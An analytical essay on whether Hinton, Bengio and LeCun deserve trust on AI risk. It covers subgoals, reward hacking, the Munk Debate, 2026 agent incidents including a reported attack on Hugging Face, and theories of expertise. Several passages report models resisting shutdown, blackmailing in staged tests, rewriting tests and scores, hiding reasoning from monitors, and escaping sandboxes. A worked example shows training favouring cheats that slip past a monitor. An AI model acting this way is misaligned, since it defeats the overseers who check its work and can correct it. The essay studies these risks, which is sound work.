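In 2023 the claim about subgoals was almost entirely theoretical, but researchers have since seen some of this behaviour in the laboratory. Hinton mentioned cases in which an AI tried to blackmail a person who threatened its task. The best known of these come from staged tests with invented companies and staff, so they show what models can do under pressure but are little guide to how often they would do it in ordinary use. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper from Bengio's organisation LawZero, cites other experiments in which models resisted shutdown while their objectives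 were incomplete, or detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. The evidence for a subgoal of staying in operation is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that AI systems seek control over people is much weaker.

Hinton sees no chance that people will give up building AI, so he does not conclude that they should. He told the One Decision podcast in *The AI threat no one knows how to stop* that "the only hope" is to work out how to develop a superintelligence that is benevolent and doesn't want to get rid of people.

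### Bengio's case: how training could produce a rogue AI

Bengio sets out his argument more formally in his May 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise*, which starts from two hypotheses. The first is that brains are biological machines, so a machine can have human-level intelligence. The second is that a computer with human-level learning ability would generally surpass people because of its technological advantages over a brain. If both are true, somebody could build a superintelligence that pursues goals on its own. Bengio argues that such a system is potentially rogue unless its goals strictly include the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.

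Most people who accept that brains are machines will accept this much, but it shows only that a rogue AI is possible. Bengio also needs a reason to think that AIs will have the wrong goals in practice. In 2023 he pointed to malicious users and to designers who specify a goal badly. More recently he has argued that ordinary training produces goals nobody chose. According to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, a summary of an April 2026 interview with him, he believes that current methods inevitably create hidden goals and that developers can't reliably patch them.

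He argues that the goals enter at two stages. A language model first learns to imitate human writing. People want to survive and get their way, so a model that imitates them well picks up some of the same tendencies. Developers then reward the model for giving answers users like and completing tasks, which strengthens any behavior that earns the reward, including flattery and cheating.

In a blog post of 11 September 2026, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio applied this to the year's incidents, in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks while trying to avoid detection. As 董 reported, he warned that the companies' attempts to correct such behaviour may be hiding it, because they reward and select the AIs that cheat without getting caught.

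A made-up case shows how this could happen. A company trains a model to write software and awards 10 points when the program passes its tests. Some problems are too hard for the model, so an honest attempt at them earns nothing. The model can cheat by deleting the test, which the company's monitor catches 90% of the time, or by writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer, which the monitor catches only 10% of the time. A cheat that is caught scores −10 points. On average, deleting the test earns 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −8 points, and the disguised cheat earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = +8. Training therefore makes the model stop deleting tests and use the disguised cheat instead. The monitor catches fewer cheats, and the company thinks it has solved the problem.

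Selection can do the same on a larger scale if a company trains several models and releases the one with the fewest detected violations. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* argues more generally that a penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying look the same in training. It is mainly about a future brain-like AI, and it extends the argument to language models only if most of their ability comes to depend on training by reward.

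Good evidence supports half of Bengio's warning, that ordinary training teaches models to cheat. Rogero (2026) explained in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that developers train on measures that only approximate what they want, such as user ratings or passed tests, so training also reinforces strategies that raise the measure without doing the job. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in four flawed training environments. In all four, models learned to exploit the flaw without being told to cheat. In one, they changed the field that held their score and left the task undone. Models do similar things outside such experiments. NIST, the US government's standards institute, notes that researchers at the evaluation group METR observed models modifying the tests or the scoring code to raise their results.

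It is harder to show that training also hides the cheating, because successfully hidden cheating can't be counted. OpenAI researchers came close in 2025, when they penalised a model for revealing a plan to cheat in its written reasoning. Under enough of this pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing the plan down.

The weak point in Bengio's argument is the step from cheating to going rogue. A model that fakes a test result for a good score need not have any goal beyond the score. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by a group that takes the danger of takeover seriously, found that current models try to look as if they have done well, sometimes at the expense of other objectives. Redwood attributed this to a jumble of motives that happened to work in training, and doubted that it reflected coherent goals or deliberate sabotage.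 Bengio answers that AI systems already have enough hacking skill and persuasiveness to do serious harm and can plan over days or weeks, and that the danger will grow as they learn to plan further ahead. The last claim seems plausible, but it is a forecast.

A partial remedy is for a company to keep some of its monitors out of training, so that no reward or penalty depends on them and the model isn't trained to evade them. Bengio wants more research on monitoring what models do, what they write in their reasoning and what happens inside the network. Monitoring only helps if a company that finds a problem looks for the cause. If it retrains the model until the monitors stop detecting the problem, it is again selecting for models that don't get caught.

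### LeCun's case: the wrong kind of machine

LeCun thinks that language models will not lead to human-level AI and that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. He also thinks engineers can make human-level machines safe through the objectives they give them.

His best-known argument against language models is that their errors accumulate as an answer gets longer. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer permanently off course, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and 1,000 tokens, that is about one chance in 23,000.

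LeCun's arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Today's models write out long chains of reasoning and backtrack when they notice errors, and agents run their own code to see whether it works. The agents in this year's incidents kept to a plan for days, which no language model could do if LeCun's assumption held.

LeCun also argues that text alone will never teach a machine how the world works, and he bases this on how much data a child takes in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain roughly 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model, and has also learned from watching and handling things. The usual replies are that most of what the eye sends is repetitive, that children born blind grow up just as intelligent, and that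 developers now also train models on images and video. None of these fully explains why a teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours while a machine needs far more practice.

In a June 2023 interview with The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site, LeCun bet that "autoregressive" language models, which write each word based on the words before it, would disappear within five years, replaced by more controllable systems. The bet runs until June 2028 but looks poor so far. The leading systems are still language models, with reasoning and tools added, and LeCun now makes an exception for mathematics and software when he says that AI only reproduces existing knowledge. His doubts are better supported when it comes to messy practical work. *what the hell happened with agi timelines in 2026* (2026), a review of the forecasting evidence recorded in July, listed complex real-world tasks among the key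 remaining gaps. Researchers were trying to measure this gap with unusual experiments, including a real café and shop where AI managers dealt with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

In the same 2023 interview, LeCun conceded that systems like ChatGPT are "intrinsically unsafe" and that a human-level system built by scaling them up would be unsafe too, but he didn't believe scaling would achieve human-level intelligence. His lack of concern therefore depends heavily on a technical forecast. If that forecast is wrong, his own argument brings him much closer to Hinton and Bengio's position.

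LeCun argues that intelligence and the ambition to dominate are separate, so people can build intelligent machines without the ambition. He said that baboons and chimpanzees compete for rank because evolution made them social animals with a hierarchy, while orangutans have no desire to dominate anybody. Among humans, he argues, the smartest are not generally the ones who want to be leaders.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a clever machine will crave power as a politician does, but Hinton's argument does not require that. His carbon dioxide machine takes over the grid because doing so helps it do its job. LeCun also compares people with other people, whose intelligence differs little, whereas Hinton compares species. Max Tegmark, interviewed for the same series, pointed out that when humans drive other species to extinction, it is usually a by-product of something else, such as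 cutting down a rainforest to make money. Orangutans live in such forests, and their lack of interest in dominating anyone has not protected them.

### Can engineers build in safe objectives?

LeCun calls his alternative objective-driven AI. Such a machine would use its world model to predict the result of each possible plan. It would score each plan on how far the predicted result falls short of the task and how badly the plan breaks a set of fixed guardrails, then choose the plan with the lowest total. One of his examples is a kitchen robot that must not swing its arm while holding a knife near people. The guardrails are part of how the robot chooses its actions, so in principle no user could override them by talking to the robot.

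A rule about knives is easy to write because everybody knows what a knife does, but a guardrail against misleading voters or weakening a government is much harder. *G* has to measure such harm correctly, and the world model has to predict it. A machine that searches through millions of plans will also tend to find the ones whose harm *G* fails to measure, for the same reason that models in training find the flaws in their tests. LeCun's design makes it clearer where the safety problem lies but doesn't solve it. In 2023 he admitted that nobody had built his solution and that "we don't know if it works", and a moment later said, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried."

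The three men's proposals overlap. Bengio's guardrail also relies on predicting harm before a machine acts. He hopes eventually to build capable agents around such a predictor by asking it different questions at each stage, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him in April 2026. When Hinton proposed in August 2025 that AI should have maternal instincts, LeCun answered that this was a simplified version of what he himself had been saying for years, and named submission to humans and empathy as the guardrails he would build in. Both want machines whose built-in aims favour people, but LeCun treats this as engineering that his colleagues will get done, while Hinton thinks nobody knows how to do it.

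LeCun's favourite comparison is with jet engines. In 2023 he said that asking today how to make human-level AI safe is like asking for safe turbojets in 1930, before anybody had built one. He is partly right, since it is hard to design safety features for a machine whose workings are unknown. But jet travel became safe partly through accidents. The Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up in the air twice in early 1954 before investigators understood that its metal was failing from fatigue. Learning from accidents may not work with a machine smarter than its inspectors, because it might hide its faults from them or leave nobody alive to learn from its failure.

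LeCun also said that if people can't make such AI safe, they won't build it. He gave the example of Project Orion, an American plan for a nuclear-powered spacecraft, which he said people abandoned because it was too dangerous. The example arguably supports Hinton and Bengio, who are asking governments to step in. Orion would have flown by setting off nuclear bombs behind itself, and the 1963 treaty in which governments banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space did much to end it.

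### The Munk Debate of June 2023

Bengio and LeCun debated each other on 22 June 2023 before a sold-out audience at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. The motion, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the motion, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

One exchange was about whether a very intelligent machine could misunderstand people badly enough to destroy them. Mitchell thought such a machine would know what people want. That answers Hinton's carbon dioxide example, in which the machine misunderstands what people want, but a machine can know what people want and still pursue something else. For example, people use contraception even though they know that evolution gave them a sex drive so that they would have children.

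The two sides also disagreed about how careful developers would be. LeCun did not believe they would be stupid enough to build something they couldn't control. Tegmark had told The Hub that commercial pressure had already "thrown all our wisdom out the window". He said thinkers had advised for years against connecting powerful systems to the internet or teaching them to write code, but companies had done both.

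Tegmark's most interesting argument is that people could lose control to AI even if machines never disobey. If AI does every job better than people, a company with a human chief executive loses to one with an AI chief executive, and an army with human generals loses to one with AI generals. Control passes to machines gradually, through decisions that are each sensible, until people are neither in charge nor needed. LeCun's guardrails would not prevent this, because each machine would be doing what its owner wanted.

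On misuse, LeCun argued that good people outnumber bad ones, are better funded, and will have more powerful AI. He cited social networks, which rely heavily on AI to find and remove terrorist propaganda. This example is less reassuring about an engineered virus, which defenders have to stop every time, than about propaganda, where a missed post does limited damage.

Mitchell considered the extinction scenarios speculative and worried that they distracted from the harms AI was already doing. Bengio responded that nobody can prepare for a danger without first admitting it exists. The two sides were partly answering different questions, because the motion did not specify how likely a disaster had to be to count as a threat. Bengio and Tegmark only had to show that the chance was worth taking seriously, and a listener could accept that while agreeing with LeCun that catastrophe was unlikely.

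The audience voted before and after the debate. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, an account by a viewer, gives the opening vote as 67% in favour and 33% against. At that point 92% said they might change their minds, but Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% had done so by the end. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, credited LeCun and Mitchell with a gain of 4%. Either way, LeCun and Mitchell won, because the rules reward the side that gains votes, but nearly two-thirds of the audience still agreed with Bengio and Tegmark. A shift this small could easily be noise. The voting system also failed at the end, so people had to vote by email, and some may not have bothered.

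### Two readings of the Hugging Face incident

Three years later, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gave both sides a real event to argue about. Hinton and LeCun agree that the agents were pursuing a task people had given them. LeCun therefore sees the attack as an ordinary security failure, but Hinton is worried because it arose from an assigned task.

Several people outside the laureates' dispute share LeCun's reading. In *What OpenAI’s rogue agent really did in the Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, said the agent had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." It did so by cheating. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, blamed weak containment and saw no inner drive towards autonomy. Forlini reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, held OpenAI's management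 responsible.

There is also evidence that the attack was preventable, as LeCun says. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, cites a *New York Times* report that two employees had told top executives they were worried about poor monitoring of new models during tests, and that the executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. This supports LeCun's account of the incident but weakens his wider case. In 2023 he said that early systems would sit in a sandbox where people could turn them off, that there was no incentive to build dangerous machines, and that disaster would not come about "just because we are careless". OpenAI's sandbox was not secure and, if the report is right, the company had a strong incentive to ignore warnings about it.

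LeCun's claim that the agents did exactly what people had asked seems to conflict with Bengio's September post, which describes agents in the recent incidents coordinating towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. Two days before that post, Bengio (2026) had called the incidents "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI" in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, published in *Time*. LeCun's and Bengio's descriptions can both be true of the same event. OpenAI gave the agents a task involving a software flaw, and they worked out for themselves the step of attacking another company, which nobody had asked them to do. This is what Hinton means by a subgoal.

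The incident is good evidence that capable agents will break rules to finish a task and hide what they are doing. These agents were trying to get a result in a test, so their behavior is poor evidence that they want power. The sandbox was also badly made, so its failure doesn't show that no sandbox can hold them. In September, Ma reported, OpenAI revealed further hacks by its agents, some of which happened after it had added safeguards in response to the first. The new safeguards may also have been badly designed, but OpenAI had the most reason to prevent a repetition and failed to, which makes LeCun's "totally preventable" harder to defend.

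### Where the disagreement could be settled

Some of the dispute is about values, such as how much risk is worth taking for better medicine. Most of it turns on questions of fact that evidence could at least partly settle:

- Can systems built on language models match people at messy, long-running work? LeCun's lack of concern depends on the answer being no. An AI that ran an ordinary business for a year without help would count heavily against him. If much larger models still can't do this in 2028, he will have been right about something that most of the industry got wrong.
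- Does cheating for a good score turn into the pursuit of longer-term goals as models become more capable? Hinton and Bengio expect that it will. Researchers can look for it by giving successive models the same chances to gain access or resources that their task doesn't require.
- Does containment keep up with capability, as LeCun expects and Hinton doubts? The useful test is a well-built sandbox against each new generation of agents.
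- How gradually will dangerous abilities arrive? LeCun expects a long period of machines that are clearly less intelligent than humans, in which engineers can correct mistakes while they are still small. The shorter that period is, the less his comparison with jet engines applies.
- Will companies hold back a system that they can't make safe? LeCun assumed in 2023 that they would. The reported reply of OpenAI's executives to their own staff is the most direct evidence so far, and it points the other way.

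## Does inventing deep learning make someone an expert on its dangers?

Whether advanced AI endangers humanity depends on how current models work, how fast they will improve, how systems behave when they pursue goals, and how companies and governments respond. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are among the world's leading experts on how neural networks learn, but that expertise covers only part of the question.

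### What a deep-learning pioneer knows

The three laureates' claim to authority is strongest on how present models work. They invented or improved many of the underlying methods, and they have spent four decades finding out which ideas fail. When Hinton argues that copies of a digital network can pool what they learn, he is talking about his own subject. But knowing how networks learn is different from knowing what a particular network has learned. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI creators race to understand their creations*, reported that AI's makers admit they can't fully control it because they don't fully understand it. The laureates don't fully understand or control it either.

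How fast AI will improve depends partly on money, chips and electricity, which economists and industry analysts follow more closely than the laureates do. It also depends on results that companies haven't published. Pioneers have a good sense of which technical obstacles are serious, but this hasn't made them good at predicting when AI will arrive. Hinton knew neural networks as well as anybody in 2015, when he told Nick Bostrom that he expected AI no sooner than 2070.

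Whether a capable AI agent would resist being switched off depends on its incentives and on how training shapes its goals. Stuart Russell illustrates the incentives with a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off because it could not then fetch the coffee. Decision theorists and economists studied incentives long before language models existed, and AI safety researchers now test how models behave when breaking a rule would help them achieve a goal. A deep-learning pioneer can follow this work more easily than most people but still has to read it to know the results.

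The laureates' research gives them no advantage in judging how societies respond to AI's dangers. LeCun's assurance that people won't build AI they can't make safe is a political judgment, and so is Hinton's remark that Congress might have only a year left to regulate. People who study how industries treat safety warnings, or how legislatures work, would be better placed to make these judgments.

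Scientists discuss these subjects together in public. In September 2026, Bengio told the UN Security Council about the year's incidents with AI agents and said that companies describe themselves as locked in a race (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He is well qualified to explain what the agents did, but whether the Council could slow the race is a question for diplomats and arms-control specialists.

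### Epistemic trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne argues that experts trespass when they pass judgment in a field where they lack expertise. He defines an expert as someone who has enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough of its skills to interpret that evidence well. Such a person can still be wrong. Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, although many of his views were mistaken.

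Ballantyne calls questions that need evidence or skills from several fields "hybridized questions". Explaining the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, for example, draws on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. AI risk is also a hybridized question, and Ballantyne thinks that experts who answer such questions from one field alone should usually be less confident.

Ballantyne considers three excuses a trespasser might offer and thinks they rarely work. One is that the trespasser's own evidence is conclusive, which nobody in the dispute over AI risk can reasonably claim.

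Another excuse is that the other field has nothing useful to add, and Ballantyne's example is astrology. LeCun comes close to this excuse when he dismisses AI safety researchers as people with an agenda. He has a point, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to choose a career in AI safety, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But Ballantyne warns that outsiders are bad at recognising when a field is worthless. Although a researcher's agenda is a reason to check an experiment carefully, LeCun would still have to show what is wrong with the results.

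The remaining excuse is that skills carry over from one field to another. In an experiment first run in 1908 and repeated in 1941, boys fired BB guns at an underwater target. Those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth, but the new task was very similar to the old one. In another study, children in Brazil could do sums while selling corn in the street but failed at similar sums on paper in school. A deep-learning expert's skills probably carry over quite well to judging whether a model could learn to deceive its trainers, but they are much less likely to help in predicting what the Senate will do.

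Some writers find Ballantyne too strict. In the Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith objected that it is unclear who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. His objection applies to AI risk. If the subject belongs to AI safety researchers, LeCun is trespassing, but if it belongs to machine-learning researchers, the philosophers who wrote early books about superintelligence were trespassing.

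In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley argue that outsiders have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, but that outsiders must also know whose opinions to take very seriously. This seems a fairer standard for the laureates, since it depends on whether they engage with the people who have worked on the subject longest and doesn't require anybody to settle whose subject it is.

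### Contributing to a field and discussing it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field and add to it, while people with interactional expertise can't do the work but can discuss it competently because they have spent so long talking with those who do. Collins gained interactional expertise himself over decades of studying physicists who search for gravitational waves. He and one of these physicists then answered the same technical questions about the field, and nine other specialists compared the answers. Seven couldn't tell who was who, and the other two took Collins for the physicist.

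All three laureates are contributory experts in deep learning. They differ more in their knowledge of how goal-directed systems behave and how people might control them.

Bengio has the best claim to contributory expertise in AI safety. It is now his main work, and LawZero's researchers publish papers on how to build a predictor without goals of its own. As chair of the International AI Safety Report, he also works with specialists in many other subjects, which should give him at least interactional expertise in some of them.

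Hinton has mostly been an interactional expert on this question. He explains the argument about subgoals well, but other people developed it, and by his own account he was too old for technical work when he left Google. That may be changing. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he recently wrote a paper on an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, with the research fellow Alan Chan as lead co-author. Ballantyne recommends this kind of collaboration. He suspects that most important questions require some trespassing, and suggests that experts "never trespass alone", since a colleague from the other field can catch their mistakes.

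LeCun is harder to classify. He still designs AI systems, and he is trying to contribute a way of controlling them, which he calls objective-driven AI. An interactional expert should also be able to state the other side's argument in a form that side would accept. LeCun showed he can do this when he answered the off-switch argument directly in his exchange with Russell. But in interviews he often rebuts the idea that intelligent machines will want to dominate, which is not what Russell or Hinton claims.

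His verdict on the Hugging Face attack also fell outside deep learning, because whether a sandbox is badly built is a question of computer security. The verdict is still fairly credible because the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward interpreted the incident in much the same way.

### Linus Pauling and vitamin C

*Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* (Ballantyne and Dunning, 2018) gives the chemist Linus Pauling as an example of an expert who went wrong outside his field. Pauling won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954 and the Peace Prize for 1962. In 1970 he published a book recommending large doses of vitamin C against the common cold, and he later promoted the vitamin as a treatment for cancer.

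In 1976 Pauling and the Scottish surgeon Ewan Cameron reported that 100 dying cancer patients who took vitamin C had lived about four times as long as 1,000 similar patients who hadn't. They had picked the comparison patients from old hospital records, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic then randomly assigned patients to vitamin C or a placebo, in trials published in 1979 and 1985, and found no benefit. Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science. Ballantyne writes that makers of vitamin C tablets paid for his campaign.

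Pauling knew a great deal about the vitamin C molecule but lacked a medical researcher's sense of how a comparison between patients can mislead. The laureates could make a similar mistake, because someone can understand a neural network without understanding what agents built from it will do in a company, an election or a war. Their prizes, like Pauling's, also bring them an audience that does not check which subject the prize was for.

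The comparison fails in an important respect, because Pauling held on to his claim after randomised trials had gone against it. Nobody can run a trial of superintelligence, so neither Hinton nor LeCun is defying such a result. Most specialists also disagreed with Pauling, but many agree with Hinton and Bengio, including Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety. According to Chivers, in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". LeCun is a little like Pauling in that he rejects the view of most safety specialists and questions their motives, but many machine-learning researchers share his doubts.

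Pauling's case is therefore a good reason not to accept a claim just because a Nobel laureate makes it, though it gives us little reason to reject the claim.

### How well AI researchers know the risk arguments

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that many ordinary machine-learning researchers don't know the main arguments about AI risk, which suggests that expertise in deep learning isn't enough to make someone an expert on its dangers. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. About two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

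Field asked participants how well they knew several technical terms, including "instrumental convergence", the specialists' name for Hinton's point about common subgoals such as staying in operation. Only 21% of participants knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it. Among academics, the latter figure was 70%. (Field's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term at all.) By contrast, every participant knew something about machine-learning algorithms.

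People who knew less about the safety terms also tended to be less worried. Among those who didn't know the term "scalable oversight" well, which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 41% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 15% of those who did. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the research.

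His figures support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and believing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in the belief. It is also unclear which causes which, since people who dismiss the danger have little reason to read about it.

The sample adds to the doubt. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported Field's own work. There were only about ten, but they knew the terms and were much more worried than the other respondents, so they could account for a good part of the correlation. People interested in AI safety may also have been more likely to reply, in which case the true share unfamiliar with instrumental convergence would be higher than 63%.

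A researcher can know an idea without knowing its name. About half of the participants (51%) agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, although far fewer knew the term for this idea. Most (77%) also thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

The survey is decent evidence that people can have successful careers in machine learning without learning the risk literature. But unfamiliarity doesn't explain LeCun's position. He argued with Russell about this idea in 2019, so he knows the argument and thinks it is wrong.

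### How much extra weight do the pioneers deserve?

Dylan Bowman took up this question in 2023, after Hinton's warnings persuaded a friend of Bowman's who had been unconvinced by the arguments about AI risk. In *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, he concludes that the three laureates deserve more weight than most other sources, but that any single expert on AI risk deserves less weight than an expert on most other problems.

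Bowman starts by giving the laureates the same credit as any other deep-learning expert. On the details of the newest models, he ranks them behind the researchers who build them. He could think of only one big paper from any of the three in the previous five years. He then adds credit because they backed neural networks early and turned out to be right.

Bowman takes back some of that credit because he thinks the pioneers were right partly for the wrong reasons. They liked neural networks because they resemble the brain, but he thinks the networks probably succeed because they can represent information in very rich ways. A reader objected that the brain is extremely capable, so imitating it was a sensible way to look for a capable machine. Bowman replied that the pioneers had still not foreseen how well the method would improve with more data and computing power.

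Many researchers hold out for unpopular ideas, and most of those ideas fail. The few who turn out to be right look far-sighted afterwards, though some were lucky, so the three laureates' early bet on neural networks may be weaker evidence of foresight than it seems. Because all three made the same bet, its success supports LeCun's reassurance as much as Hinton's warning.

Bowman's last point is that the pioneers, like nearly everyone else, failed to predict how quickly AI would advance in the years before he wrote. He thinks this should lower trust in all forecasts about AI. A physicist predicting the power of an atomic bomb, or a climatologist predicting how fast the Earth will warm, has a tested theory, but nobody has one for AI risk. That is why he thinks his friend shifted too far in response to one man's opinion.

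Bowman's ranking seems about right, except that it treats the three laureates as a group. Bengio has spent far more time on AI safety than LeCun has since 2023, and he deserves more weight on that subject than he did when Bowman was writing.

### The people who see new models first

Bowman's point about the newest models became much more important in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) stressed that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, not fake. Coxon also said that researchers carry on because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop.

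Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

On 9 September, Bengio commented on the resignation, saying that scientists at the leading laboratories can often see risks months before a model reaches the public and that society has to take their views seriously, 董 reported. So one of the field's most famous scientists was telling people to listen to a researcher almost nobody had heard of a day earlier, because of what that researcher had been able to see.

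People inside AI companies know much more about unreleased models than outsiders do. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Some of these models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring it. An outside laureate cannot observe this unless a company shows him. The public also relies on the companies to disclose such behavior. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* notes that the companies themselves announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments. Bengio and Stix (2025), in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*,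 had already warned that private development inside companies was a serious threat to society.

Insiders' observations are stronger evidence than their predictions. Coxon told Axios that it is now "just a daily fact" of his work that models know when people are testing them (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026), and he was well placed to observe this. But he also told CNN that current models are not what scares him (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). He fears AI that makes itself more intelligent, and that fear rests on a forecast. He also had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would make companies cut corners later.

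Ballantyne's test applies to insiders too. Coxon worked on pretraining, which is closer to the laureates' old work than to AI safety, so his job gave him early access to new models but no special training in how goal-directed systems behave. Hubinger has both the access and the training. Insiders also disagree. Some of Mills's sources think the control problem can be solved, while others want companies to stop training new models. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reported that security experts see the incidents on record as grounds for tighter oversight, not panic. These experts know less than Coxon about unreleased models but more about how organisations contain dangerous software.

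Working close to the technology can also distort judgment. In an October letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) again admitted that "motivated reasoning" had made him play down the risks. Laboratory staff face the same temptation, and many also own shares. Coxon left two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares, although he still has some in OpenAI.

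Bengio's advice creates a problem for the argument he made a month earlier. If the researchers who care most about safety leave, they will be free to speak, but within a few months they will no longer know what the newest models can do.

### Is anyone an expert on superintelligence?

One could reply that there are no experts on superintelligence, because nobody has built or studied one. Bowman says there are "no real experts in this domain", and Hinton says the risk is hard to estimate for the same reason. In Collins and Evans's terms, nobody can yet have contributory expertise in controlling a superintelligence, because there is no such work to do.

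This is largely correct, and it counts against confident forecasts on both sides. Establishing that the chance of extinction is close to zero would take as much knowledge of future machines as establishing that it is 10%, so LeCun is no better placed to dismiss the danger than Hinton is to estimate it.

Some people's opinions are still better grounded than others'. Ballantyne allows that a field full of open questions can have experts, people who can tell what is known from what isn't. Someone who has studied how models cheat, and how often attempts to stop them have failed, has better grounds for a view about more capable models than someone who hasn't. This advantage shrinks as the systems being forecast become less like any that exist.

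Ballantyne also suggests that experts can stay within their competence by making conditional claims. A deep-learning expert can say what would follow if companies built a certain kind of system, and leave others to judge whether they will. LeCun made such a claim in 2023 when he conceded that a human-level system made by scaling up ChatGPT would be unsafe. His claim is about neural networks, which he knows as well as anybody, and Hinton and Bengio agree with it.

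## How can a non-expert choose between laureates who disagree?

In December 2024 Hinton put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years at 10% to 20%. LeCun says he isn't worried about extinction at all. People who can't judge the technical arguments still have to decide how much to believe each man. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called this the novice/two-expert problem. By a novice he meant someone with no opinion on the subject, or too little confidence in their opinion to judge experts by it. Goldman thought novices could often do better than the blind trust that another philosopher, John Hardwig, had attributed to laypeople. They could collect evidence about the experts themselves, just as a juror who didn't see the crime can find out whether a witness was there and has good eyesight.

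### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice could use:

- The arguments each expert gives. A novice usually can't check the technical premises, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other has no reply.
- Agreement from other experts.
- Appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts, including degrees and prizes.
- Interests and biases that could distort an expert's opinion.
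- Track record, meaning how often an expert's past answers turned out to be right.

Arguments and credentials give a novice little help in this dispute. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies may only show debating skill, and in the Munk Debate both sides had replies and the audience's views barely changed. As for credentials, Bengio passed a million citations on Google Scholar in 2025, but his citations, like the laureates' prizes, are mostly for deep learning, which nobody doubts LeCun understands.

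### What other AI researchers think

If nearly all AI researchers sided with one of the laureates, a non-expert would have a good reason to do the same. The best-known attempt to find out is a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that the median respondent gave a 5% chance of extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as human extinction. Of the respondents, 38% put the chance at 10% or higher, but 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

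On these figures, Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% is fairly ordinary for an AI researcher. LeCun isn't alone either, since about 42% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, though that doesn't mean they were unworried.

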